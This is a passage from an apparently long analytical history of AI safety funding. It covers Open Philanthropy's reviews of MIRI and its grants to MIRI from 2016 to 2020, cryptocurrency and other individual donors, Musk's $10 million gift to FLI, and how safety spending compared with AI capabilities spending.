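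The review had other limitations. The reviewers knew whose work they were reading, and Open Philanthropy does not mention giving them similar papers from other groups for comparison. It asked its advisers how promising the work seemed compared with other approaches to safe AI, but they had to answer from their general knowledge of the field. One found Fallenstein and Kumar's paper about as promising as other research proposals they had seen, such as those submitted to FLI. The other adviser who reviewed it found it less promising than usual. Even so, few funders review a half-million-dollar grant this thoroughly, and Open Philanthropy published almost nothing comparable about OpenAI, which received sixty times as much.

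### How Open Philanthropy arrived at $500,000

Open Philanthropy reported that MIRI had reserves of $2.4 million to $2.6 million, enough for roughly 15 months on its budget of about $2 million a year. MIRI's income in 2015 was $1.6 million, slightly less than its expenses. For 2016, MIRI expected to spend $1.8 million to $2 million and to receive $1.6 million to $2 million from other supporters.

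Soares wanted MIRI to be much larger. He said that with a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. MIRI could then employ nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. He would put any further money into prizes for solving open problems in AI safety, and MIRI hoped to have $5 million for them.

The largest grant Open Philanthropy considered was $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It rejected this mainly because of its doubts about agent foundations. Even after twelve reviews and 100 hours of Dewey's time, it thought one could argue for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

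Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000, the amount it thought would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". It saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it enough to fund all its needs. The amount was also close to what Open Philanthropy expected to pay some of the better-funded academics in the field, although it stressed that it did not consider MIRI's research alone as valuable as theirs.

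Some of that value came from MIRI's earlier work. Open Philanthropy knew of detailed writing by MIRI on the alignment problem from as early as 2001, when very few others paid the problem much attention. Open Philanthropy's advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for this. MIRI had also helped start other groups and might attract technical people who would not otherwise work on AI risks. Part of the grant was compensation for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

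Open Philanthropy was also unsure of its verdict. Few people were clearly qualified to judge this research, and of the four advisers, Christiano had thought about the subject longest and tended to be the most optimistic about the research. MIRI had also just announced a second research agenda that was closer to modern machine learning and might turn out better. However, Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI often communicated undiplomatically, and that this had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem or afraid to be associated with it.

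Other donors may have taken the signal as more negative than Open Philanthropy intended. Four days before its 2016 fundraiser ended, MIRI had received about $1.02 million from other donors that year. This was at least $580,000 less than it had planned for, a shortfall larger than the grant. Soares wondered whether donors now expected Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI, while a sceptic suggested that the lukewarm review had made them less enthusiastic. If either explanation accounts for most of the shortfall, the grant added little or nothing to MIRI's income that year.

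### MIRI's predictions and its reply

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. Soares estimated the chances that outside reviewers would consider each paper bad, "meh" or good, and warned that he had not thought very hard about the numbers.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | Actual reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two unenthusiastic outside reviews |
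| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two largely negative outside reviews |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Fallenstein and Kumar's paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | One favourable outside review |

He correctly expected a generally cool reception, but one of his predictions was too pessimistic and another was too optimistic. He gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper only a 10% chance of a good review, and it received one. He also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one reviewer decided that the proof in "Asymptotic Convergence" did not establish its result.

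MIRI argued that outsiders would probably be unimpressed whether or not it was making progress. If so, their lack of enthusiasm was only weak evidence against progress. Soares's figures imply that an important paper like "Inductive Coherence" had an 80% chance of not getting a good review. If the chance for an unimportant paper was 95%, a reader who initially gave the paper a 50% chance of being important should lower that only to about 46% after it failed to get a good review.

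This argument defends MIRI against the reviews but gives donors no positive reason to believe in the research. Eliezer Yudkowsky's comments, which Soares included in his reply, made the work even harder to test. Yudkowsky thought that impressive-looking mathematics was usually a sign that MIRI was still confused, and that the most useful ideas would seem simple enough for a reviewer to think they could have had them too. He may have been right about how new fields develop, but unimportant ideas would often look simple too, so donors would need some other way to tell them from useful ones.

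When it announced the grant, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and mostly reasonable, and suggested that its own poor explanations might account for some of the criticism. Its main defence was that the two logical uncertainty papers reviewers liked least had led directly to logical induction. Soares made the same argument at greater length. He agreed that "Inductive Coherence" had no natural examples, and he agreed with one adviser that designers would probably be unable to prove strong claims about their AI systems.

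Soares traced most of the remaining disagreement to two questions. He thought it would be much harder to align very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he was more hopeful that basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI came first. Mathematical reviews of individual papers could not settle either question. Dewey addressed them more directly in his 100 hours of study but remained unconvinced.

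Soares later took some of the blame for this. He had tried to answer Dewey's questions about which specific failures the research would prevent, even though MIRI did not choose its problems that way. Halfway through the process, Dewey wrote down what he had understood, and the two found they had misunderstood each other on many points. A sceptic replied that Dewey had worked with MIRI before and was about as well prepared and sympathetic a listener as it could hope for, so if MIRI couldn't explain itself to him, it had little chance with the wider field.

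### A donor who gave anyway

One donor who knew several of MIRI's staff agreed with much of the review and chose MIRI for his annual donation that year. He had previously thought that connecting AI safety with mainstream research was more important, and he still wasn't convinced that agent foundations or any other agenda was the right one. But by the end of 2016, larger funders were paying for the mainstream work, which in his view lacked people more than money. MIRI had candidates to hire and had missed its fundraising target, so additional donations would probably make more difference there.

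The donor thought that the comparison with a graduate student was unfair to MIRI. He found it plausible that MIRI's work matched that of some of the most talented mathematics doctoral students he knew at Oxford, which is much better than the review's wording suggested. He also thought it easier to make quick progress in an established field than to work out how to state the problems of a new one. Steinhardt, one of the advisers, replied that the reviewers had also cared about how the problems were stated, and that several had concluded that MIRI's definitions did not capture the problem it wanted to solve. The donor conceded part of the point, but remained more willing to believe that MIRI had something valuable and was explaining it badly.

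His argument holds if MIRI's research has a reasonable chance of mattering and too few other people are willing to fund it, even if the research is no better than anyone else's. A former MIRI executive who by then worked at Open Philanthropy, but had no part in the grant, donated for similar reasons. Open Philanthropy justified the $500,000 partly by the same idea, that unusual research is less likely to find funding elsewhere.

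### The 2017 renewal

In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it would probably renew the grant after a year and reassess MIRI more thoroughly after two. To continue funding beyond that point, it said it would probably want a stronger case for the relevance of agent foundations, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. Instead, after one year it committed $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the previous rate.

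Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for acting sooner than planned. The first was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. The machine learning community generally considered this researcher outstanding, as did at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparably qualified who was as excited about MIRI's work.

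The second reason was that a large grant to MIRI was no longer as strong a signal. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had made few grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI might have looked like a judgment about which kind of research was best. By October 2017 it was also supporting OpenAI, CHAI and machine learning researchers at several universities.

Open Philanthropy also set a new target of covering about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that the grant was half of MIRI's conservative estimate of what it could usefully spend in 2018–2020, which implies a full estimate of $2.5 million a year. Open Philanthropy made the increase conditional on MIRI's ability to raise the other half, and was open to giving more if MIRI grew and other donors kept pace. It usually avoided paying more than half of an organisation's costs, partly because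 the organisation would be in trouble if Open Philanthropy withdrew.

One favourable review is weak evidence that a research programme is good, particularly when most other informed opinion is unfavourable. Open Philanthropy admitted that its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical. A funder that keeps looking for a favourable reviewer will also tend to find one. If each suitable researcher had a one in ten chance of being enthusiastic, asking ten of them would produce at least one enthusiast about 65% of the time. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked about logical induction, so outsiders can't tell how much this matters.

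Open Philanthropy did not publish the review. When someone asked for more detail in 2018, it replied that its assessment had relied largely on the reviewer's reasoning and that it did not have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's name. In 2016, it had published most of the reviews of three papers, without the reviewers' names, to explain a grant less than a seventh as large.

Open Philanthropy claimed only that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", considering how different it was from other safety work. It did not claim that MIRI's approach was probably right. It said the review had made its claim much more secure, and one favourable review can reasonably support a claim that modest. Open Philanthropy already had several sceptics, so another would not have changed much, but this reviewer was the first admirer of such standing,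 which removed a specific objection.

Dewey had made that objection earlier in 2017. He thought that if agent foundations were really promising, it should have won more strong supporters among AI researchers. He acknowledged that good work can go unrecognised, and considered MIRI's research on decision theory a significant advance even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. He put the chance that agent foundations would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20% if the research matured and there was little other alignment work. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other approaches. He was most hopeful about training AI systems to reason from human examples and feedback.

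Dewey's 10% may be high enough for a funder that accepts long odds when the stakes are high. But he was estimating the value of mature research, which MIRI might never produce, and his figure was for the whole programme rather than for what an additional $1.25 million a year would achieve. The renewal is therefore easier to defend as a bet on an unusual group than as a judgment that logical induction had made AI safer.

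The review probably also affected the size of the grant less than Open Philanthropy's explanation suggests. The grant of $1.25 million a year was within the range Open Philanthropy had considered defensible in 2016. Without the worry about signalling, it could have moved towards the top of that range with only slightly more confidence in the research. It then set the exact amount by aiming to cover half of MIRI's budget, so the figure depended mainly on how fast MIRI wanted to grow. As a result, MIRI received more each year than the $1.11 million Open Philanthropy was paying CHAI, although Open Philanthropy had much stronger reservations about MIRI's research.

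### The grants of 2019 and 2020

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records $2,652,500 over two years, on top of the 2017 grant. The original award was $2,112,500, and Open Philanthropy added the rest in November 2019. According to MIRI (2019), the original award raised Open Philanthropy's support from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $2.31 million in 2019. The 2018 figure includes $150,000 for a retraining programme, through which Open Philanthropy expected MIRI to pay programmers stipends while they spent three to six months moving into AI safety.

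A new committee of Open Philanthropy staff and outside advisers set the size of the 2019 grant by averaging the amounts its members voted for. Averaging limits the influence of a single enthusiast or sceptic, which had been the obvious weakness of the 2017 decision, but it also makes the result harder to explain. If one member votes for nothing because the research seems useless and another votes for $4 million because it seems vital, the average is $2 million, which neither argued for.

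The committee also set the size of the last and largest grant, $7,703,750 over two years, made in 2020. Together with the remaining half of the original 2019 award, this brought Open Philanthropy's support to $4.38 million a year. MIRI (2020) expected this to cover roughly 60% of its budgets for 2020 and 2021, somewhat above Open Philanthropy's usual limit of half. The 60% figure implies planned spending of about $7.3 million a year, nearly four times what MIRI spent in 2017.

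Most of the 2020 money came from Good Ventures, whose *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) lists $6,243,750. The other $1.46 million was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, through a new partnership with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership and other funders paid his share, so MIRI received the same amount.

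| Year | Grant | Period | How Open Philanthropy chose the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Signal of moderate support |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Half of MIRI's expected budget |
| 2018 | $150,000 | not stated | Cost of a specific programme |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Committee average, with a later addition |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Committee average |
| Total | $14,756,250 | | |

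More than half of the total came in 2020, when Open Philanthropy published very little about its reasons. For both committee grants, it said only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. But in 2016 it had thought it probably wouldn't fund MIRI for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research. The review of logical induction strengthened the case somewhat, but Open Philanthropy published no later technical assessment to justify another large increase. Yearly support had grown almost ninefold, while the public case for it was still largely the one from 2016 and 2017. The committee's outside advisers may have had good private reasons for the increase.

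Open Philanthropy does not appear to have given MIRI general support again after 2020. If the two-year grant it awarded that February ran from the award date, the money ended in early 2022. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy decided against another renewal or MIRI didn't ask for one.

MIRI now campaigns publicly against the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It uses a banner on its website to urge readers not to accept superintelligence, and it held a public fundraiser in 2025. In its 2016 assessment of MIRI, Open Philanthropy considered the institute's early warnings about alignment one of its most valuable contributions, but worried that MIRI's communication style put off the researchers it most needed to persuade.

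## Individual donors: Elon Musk, cryptocurrency holders and smaller givers

Elon Musk funded AI safety research before Open Philanthropy made it a priority. He promised FLI $10 million in January 2015, and researchers were still spending that money in 2017. By then, people who had grown rich from cryptocurrency had also begun giving large sums. Largely because of them, individuals gave MIRI more in 2017 than Open Philanthropy did.

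### Musk's gift and FLI's call for proposals

*Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) announced the gift on 22 January, the day FLI opened its call for proposals. Musk later gave several times as much to OpenAI, which did not yet exist. Musk said that leading AI researchers thought safety was important and that he agreed with them, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015).

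The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million in a first round. Small teams could apply for project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, and larger teams could apply for $500,000 to $1.5 million to set up a centre for AI policy. FLI expected about half the money to go to computer science and a fifth to policy, with the rest divided between education and the study of law, ethics and economics. FLI wanted projects too speculative or long-term for government science agencies, and excluded research that aimed only to make AI more capable. It capped university overheads at 15% of a grant.

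Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July FLI chose 37 projects, to which it planned to give about $7 million. Nick Bostrom received $1.5 million for a strategy centre run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge, and Fallenstein's project at MIRI received $250,000. Grants to the 36 projects other than Bostrom's averaged about $150,000, often for three years' work. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a slightly lower total of $6.5 million, perhaps because some grants shrank after the announcement.

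Musk's money for the round was capped at $6 million. Open Philanthropy thought this would leave several promising proposals without funding, so it added $1,186,000. It had told FLI in May that it would give at least $1 million, and its staff and advisers then took part in the selection. Dario Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 of the first-round proposals. Ten of them advanced and four won grants. Howie Lempel, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, helped redesign the budgets of about ten projects.

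### Why researchers were still spending it in 2017

FLI had to pay out Musk's $6 million at $2 million a year for three years. *Grants Timeline* (Kumar, 2016) lists 1 September 2015 as the start of the grants and 31 August 2018 as the end of the multi-year ones. 2017 therefore covered the last eight months of the second grant year and the first four of the third. If researchers spent the money evenly, they used about $2 million of Musk's gift in 2017. Farquhar forecast a similar amount for that year from the whole programme, including Bostrom's centre.

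The even schedule was awkward for FLI because some projects lasted only a year or two. Suppose FLI had promised $1.5 million a year to three-year projects and spent the other $500,000 of the first year's money on one-year projects. It would have had $500,000 left over in each of the next two years and no projects to spend it on. Open Philanthropy explained that its money solved this problem because FLI could use it for the shorter projects. Many applicants also agreed to spread their work over a longer period.

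FLI reserved the other $4 million of Musk's gift for whichever research areas turned out to be most promising. Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000 in 2017, mainly to help it organise another call for proposals, this time only for technical research.

### What the programme had achieved by April 2017

About halfway through the three years, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) assessed the results. FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. These numbers show that the researchers were busy, but they are weak evidence about whether the work made AI safer.

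Daniel Dewey thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine probably would not have happened without FLI and seemed good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them. He was less impressed by six projects on policy and strategy, which Open Philanthropy would probably not have funded. Eight more grants went to people or groups in the effective altruism community who might well have done similar work anyway. On this count, Musk's programme clearly made a difference to about a third of the projects.

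Dewey had low confidence in these judgements because he had not studied the projects in depth. He had also helped FLI run the programme before joining Open Philanthropy, so he was partly assessing his own work.

About eight of the projects would not have been funded without Open Philanthropy's money. Six of them had gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. Lempel thought the results justified Open Philanthropy's contribution, but he was less sure they justified the large amount of time he spent on it.

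Open Philanthropy was surprised by how small many of the project budgets were, often around $60,000 a year, which was less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. FLI had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Smaller grants let FLI support more people, but few of them could have worked on safety full-time. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the small grants were one reason. It thought this might also explain why so few of the projects involved deep learning.

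Open Philanthropy had also grown more worried that researchers would describe their existing work as safety research to get money. But the programme also supported a workshop that Jacob Steinhardt ran at a major machine learning conference in 2016, and it may have encouraged researchers in neighbouring fields to consider what they could do about safety.

### MIRI's best year

MIRI published unusually detailed fundraising figures, so it is the best example of individual giving in 2017. On 30 May it received $1.01 million from an anonymous investor in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. This was the largest donation MIRI had ever received, and *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) called it a surprise.

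MIRI had raised about $3.16 million in 2017 when it began its December fundraiser, including the anonymous gift and $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy (MIRI, 2017). The fundraiser added $2,504,625 from 358 donors, bringing the year's total to about $5.7 million. MIRI later put its 2017 spending at $2.1 million. In *2017 in review* (2018), MIRI called it its best fundraising year so far and credited both Open Philanthropy and the cryptocurrency boom.

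Open Philanthropy's payment was about 22% of the total. Some of the rest may have come from other institutions, but the May gift and the December fundraiser, excluding $100,000 from BERI, brought in $3.4 million, probably almost all from individuals. That is 2.7 times what Open Philanthropy paid MIRI in 2017. A list of recommended grants would suggest that Open Philanthropy gave more than individuals did, because it would show the whole three-year commitment under 2017.

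The December money came from a few large donors and many small ones. MIRI named the largest gifts and gave totals for two groups of smaller ones:

| Source | Donors | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | 1 | $763,970 | 30.5% |
| Christian Calderon | 1 | $367,575 | 14.7% |
| Match from three poker players | 3 | $300,000 | 12.0% |
| BERI | 1 | $100,000 | 4.0% |
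| Marius van Voorden | 1 | $59,251 | 2.4% |
| Gifts of $5,000 to $50,000 | 42 | $631,595 | 25.2% |
| Gifts of $500 to $5,000 | 75 | $113,556 | 4.5% |
| Everything else | about 234 | $168,678 | 6.7% |
| Total | 358 | $2,504,625 | 100% |

The last row is the remainder of the total. If those 234 donors each gave less than $500, they supplied at most $117,000, so at least $50,000 must have come from other sources, such as employers who matched their staff's donations.

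Buterin and Calderon together gave 45% of the money. The seven largest sources supplied almost two thirds, and the next 42 donors brought the total to 89%. The other 309, 86% of all donors, gave the remaining 11%.

The poker players, Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley, offered to match donations to MIRI and nine other charities dollar for dollar. Donors reached the $300,000 limit on MIRI's match within two weeks. Without Buterin's and Calderon's donations, MIRI would still have raised $1.37 million, more than its highest target of $1.25 million. Without the matching money either, it would have raised $1.07 million, short of that target but above the $850,000 it needed for its main two-year growth plan.

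### What it meant that two thirds came in cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency made up about $1.65 million (66%) of the December total. Six people (Buterin, Calderon, van Voorden and the three poker players) gave 90% of the cryptocurrency.

Ether cost less than $10 at the start of 2017 and more than $700 at the end. Someone who bought $2,000 worth in early January could have given away $100,000 in late December and still had tens of thousands of dollars left. Many of MIRI's donors may have given generously because they had much more to give, so their gifts weren't good evidence that they had become more impressed by its research.

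MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) reports $951,817 from 348 donors, which was almost as many donors as in 2017 but much less money. Cryptocurrency prices had fallen, and cryptocurrency holders gave only about 6% of the total, or roughly $57,000. This was about $1.6 million less than they gave in 2017, which accounts for the whole fall in the total. Other donations rose from about $850,000 to $895,000, but the 2018 figure includes most or all of a $229,000 match through another poker players' drive, and the equivalent match in 2017 had come in cryptocurrency. Without the match, other donations fell by about a fifth.

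MIRI's income for the whole of 2018 held up much better than the fundraiser. MIRI had raised about $4.3 million by late November (MIRI 2018), including $1.02 million from another anonymous Ethereum investor, in Canada, announced that summer (MIRI 2018). With the fundraiser, the total for 2018 was probably a little over $5 million, not far below 2017. A boom can help a charity for some time after prices peak, because donors don't all give at once.

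A charity that keeps donated coins also takes on the risk that their price will change. MIRI had faced this risk with an earlier gift from Jed McCaleb, the creator of the payment network Ripple, who gave it about $500,000 in Ripple's currency, XRP. CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* noted that MIRI would not convert it all into dollars immediately, so the gift's eventual value would depend on the market.

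MIRI planned sensibly for the boom to end. It thought it "unwise to bank on unpredictable windfalls", so it left large surprise gifts out of its forecasts. It also raised its reserve target from 12 months of spending to 18. But it grew faster than planned. In December 2017 it expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019, but by November 2018 it expected to spend $3.5 million that year. It still had about a year and a half of reserves, so the windfall had paid for both faster hiring and a safety margin.

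### Jaan Tallinn's giving

Tallinn had been funding the field since its early years and helped found FLI. He gave partly in his own name and partly through organisations that chose the recipients. According to Timelines, BERI transferred the grants programme it ran with his money to the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019.

It is unclear how much Tallinn gave BERI in 2017, but his support for MIRI over the years is easier to trace. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists $1,631,447 from Tallinn himself, $1,101,000 from BERI and $3,372,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These total $6.1 million, more than the $5.4 million from Buterin. The total is an upper limit on what Tallinn gave through these three routes, because BERI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also had money from other sources.

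Passing money through BERI let Tallinn support many projects without investigating each one, but it also let other people influence where his money went. How much he gave still depended heavily on the cryptocurrency market. Timelines puts his grantmaking in 2021 at $15 million to $20 million, and attributes this large increase mostly to the rising price of ether and a pledge he had made the year before.

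### Funds for small donors

People with less money could also leave the choice of recipients to a fund manager. Effective Altruism Funds opened in 2017 with several funds for different causes, including the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported AI safety among other work. Delegating the choice was useful for someone with $1,000 to give, who could hardly justify spending weeks comparing research groups.

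Nick Beckstead, who had investigated the grants to MIRI and FHI for Open Philanthropy, managed the Long-Term Future Fund. Small donors to the fund got an experienced grantmaker at no charge, but they added little independent judgement to the field because Beckstead, who chose the grants, already advised the field's largest funder.

The fund was also slow to spend. Its main grants came in August 2018, when it and a companion fund paid $917,000 to five organisations, according to a summary of the *July 2018* grants. MIRI received $489,000, just over half. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) explains that Beckstead set the sums roughly in proportion to each organisation's staff, but gave MIRI somewhat more because donors had shown more interest in the Long-Term Future Fund. He left out university groups because university rules would make it hard for them to use the money to save staff time.

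Beckstead then stepped down, and the fund's next round was much smaller. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) lists $95,500 in grants to four recipients, a mix of newer and more established projects. The fund had about $120,000 available and had seen other promising applications, but it had not left enough time to evaluate them before the end-of-year giving season.

Small donors could have more effect when matching rules favoured them. In November 2018 the company WeTrust ran a matching campaign in ether for 18 charities, using a formula Buterin had helped devise. In its basic form, the formula adds up the square roots of the donations and squares the result. One donor who gives $100 produces a score of 100, while 100 donors who give $1 each produce 10,000. MIRI had 64 qualifying donations, almost three times as many as the runner-up, and received over 91% of the matching money. However, the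 whole campaign brought MIRI only about $31,000, too little to replace a donor like Buterin.

### Speed, independence and the lack of review

Individuals could act much faster than Open Philanthropy. Musk promised FLI $10 million within weeks of a conference. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI its first $500,000 only after a long review, while the anonymous investor gave twice as much without MIRI knowing it was coming. For a small research group that has found someone to hire, a quick gift may be worth much more than the same amount a year later.

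Individual donors also didn't need to worry, as Open Philanthropy had in 2016, that a large gift to MIRI would look like an endorsement of its research. Few people would have read a gift from Calderon that way. Individuals could therefore support work that most experts doubted, and if enough of them did, the field depended less on one foundation being right.

Individual donors' gifts made it easier for Open Philanthropy to give more, because it tied its support to what MIRI could raise elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's support probably also led some donors to trust MIRI more.

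Because they gave so quickly, few of these donors reviewed the research as thoroughly as Open Philanthropy had. The donor who surprised MIRI with $1.01 million can't have spent months questioning its staff about the gift. Some donors had followed MIRI for years, though, and a few put a great deal of work into evaluating the research. The *2018 AI Safety Literature Review*, for instance, is one donor's survey of a year's research by MIRI, FHI, CHAI and others, written to help other donors choose between them. But a donor who relied on such a survey was trusting one person's reading of a difficult field.

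Donors had even less information for judging MIRI's work after it stopped publishing much of its research in late 2018. Several told the organization that they disagreed with the new policy or no longer had enough information to compare MIRI with other charities. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists this among the possible reasons for a poor result that year, along with changes to US tax law and donors waiting for the price of ether to recover.

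MIRI's fundraisers show how much depended on a few people:

| Fundraiser | Donors | Total raised | Average per donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | 263 | $631,957 | $2,400 |
| December 2017 | 358 | $2,504,625 | $7,000 |
| Late 2018 | 348 | $951,817 | $2,700 |
| December 2019 | at least 259 | $601,120 | $2,300 |

Soares (2015), in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, described that year's fundraiser as MIRI's biggest so far. It had almost three quarters as many donors as the 2017 fundraiser but raised only a quarter as much. In its 2019 review, MIRI said that one to four large donors strongly affected the result each year and that many of them gave only once or occasionally. It received no gift over $100,000 in the 2019 fundraiser.

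Large donors can also leave the field. The Thiel Foundation gave MIRI a total of $1,627,000, but Peter Thiel appears to have stopped donating in this area after 2015. Foundations can stop giving too, but a multi-year grant gives the recipient more warning.

### The 2021 gifts and MIRI's donors since then

The cryptocurrency market rose sharply again in 2021, and MIRI received two gifts far larger than those of 2017. An anonymous investor gave $15,592,829 and Vitalik Buterin gave $4,378,159, as MIRI announced in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*. Together they gave almost $20 million, more than all of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI from 2016 to 2020.

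The anonymous donor gave MKR, a token whose holders can vote on how a cryptocurrency lending project operates. MIRI sold the tokens, so it no longer had to worry about their price. The donor limited MIRI to spending $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, with the remaining $5.6 million available in 2025. This made the gift much like a five-year foundation grant. Musk had restricted his gift to FLI in a similar way, but a fixed schedule was probably more helpful to MIRI, which had permanent staff to pay.

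MIRI has published conflicting accounts of who this donor was. The 2021 announcement said it was the investor who had given $1.01 million in 2017. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* instead says it was the one who gave in 2018, and lists the 2017 donor separately. The later account is probably correct because it explicitly distinguishes the two donors, whose first gifts were similar enough in size to be easily confused.

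The gifts were well timed, because Open Philanthropy's last grant was due to run out in early 2022. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. The anonymous donor's $2.5 million a year could cover 46% of MIRI's expenses in 2022, when spending was lowest. MIRI (2024) said it had not needed a formal fundraiser since 2019 because of the support it received in 2020 and 2021 and its reduced research plans.

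In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a new funder connected to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began making grants for AI safety. It collapsed with the exchange that November, leaving the projects it had supported unsure of their funding.

MIRI held its next public fundraiser in December 2025. About 350 people gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching funds, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI had hoped for $6 million and thought weak cryptocurrency prices might have reduced donations. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

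These sums total $16.3 million, of which Moskovitz supplied 61% and the roughly 350 donors to the fundraiser 11%. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had also provided most of the money for Open Philanthropy's earlier grants to MIRI, but this time MIRI credited the gift to him personally. MIRI's number of donors has hardly changed since 2017, and it still depends on a few very rich people to pay for most of its work.

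## How alignment funding compared with spending on AI capabilities

The $10.5 million in AI safety funding that AI Impacts forecast for 2017 would have been a record, but it was far less than companies and governments were spending on AI capabilities. Estimates of capabilities spending from that time range from about $3 billion to $39 billion a year. They differ so much because each covers a different part of the industry, and none covers research alone.

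### What the capabilities figures measure

The highest estimate comes from McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm. Its *How artificial intelligence can deliver real value to companies* puts investment in AI at $26 billion to $39 billion in 2016, three times as much as three years earlier. Most of this was internal research and development at large digital companies such as Google, Amazon and Baidu. The estimate is very rough, and the gap between its low and high ends is almost 2,000 times what the whole AI safety field spent that year. Any such estimate depends on choices such as whether to count an engineer who improves Amazon's product recommendations as working on AI.

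AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* gives a provisional figure of about $5 billion for equity investment in AI start-ups in 2016. AI Impacts took the number from CB Insights, a firm that tracks start-ups, and had not checked it. CB Insights counted 658 deals with more than 550 companies worldwide, up from 160 deals in 2012. It included companies that used AI in healthcare, advertising or finance as well as those developing general-purpose AI, but excluded robot makers. Start-ups may take several years to spend the money they raise, so the $5 billion is more like the total grants recommended in a year than a year's spending.

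The AI Index, a yearly report that a Stanford University group first published in 2017, includes a narrower measure. According to The Irish Times, it tracks annual venture capital investment in US start-ups that develop AI systems, which had grown sixfold since 2000. Computerworld gives the amount as about $3.3 billion. This roughly matches the CB Insights data, in which US companies made 62% of the deals, since 62% of $5 billion is $3.1 billion. The two figures therefore mostly describe the same money, and adding them would count it twice.

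Figures for government spending are harder to collect. AI Impacts found that the US National Science Foundation planned to spend $194.9 million in 2016 on the division that includes AI. Only one of the division's three programmes is mainly about AI, and a third of the money would be about $65 million if the programmes shared it equally. South Korea announced it would spend $840 million on AI by 2020, or roughly $170 million a year over five years. Some of the other government figures that AI Impacts lists don't measure AI spending. China's $15 billion was the size of the AI market it hoped to create by 2018, and Japan's ¥26 trillion was for a five-year plan covering science and technology in general.

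DeepMind's accounts are the most useful source for a comparison with AI safety spending, because DeepMind was mainly a research laboratory and was explicitly trying to build general AI. British law required it to file accounts even though Google owned it. In 2016 it spent £104.7 million on staff and related costs and another £41.1 million on services such as property and running its computer systems, according to Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*. Business Insider's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions* puts its total expenses at £164 million ($213 million) in 2016 and £333.8 million ($433 million) in 2017. DeepMind attributed the increase mainly to technical infrastructure and staff.

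Some of this money paid for products. DeepMind had £54.4 million in revenue in 2017, mostly from work such as using AI to cool Google's data centers, and it also had a healthcare business. But its expenses were six times its revenue.

### Comparing the totals

The table divides each figure by Farquhar's estimate of AI safety spending in the same year, which was $6.56 million for 2016 and $10.5 million for 2017.

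| What is counted | Year | Amount | Multiple of AI safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate investment in AI | 2016 | $26–39 billion | 4,000–5,900 |
| Equity deals with AI start-ups | 2016 | $5 billion | 760 |
| DeepMind's expenses | 2016 | $213 million | 32 |
| DeepMind's expenses | 2017 | $433 million | 41 |
| US National Science Foundation's AI programme (assumed share) | 2016 | $65 million | 10 |

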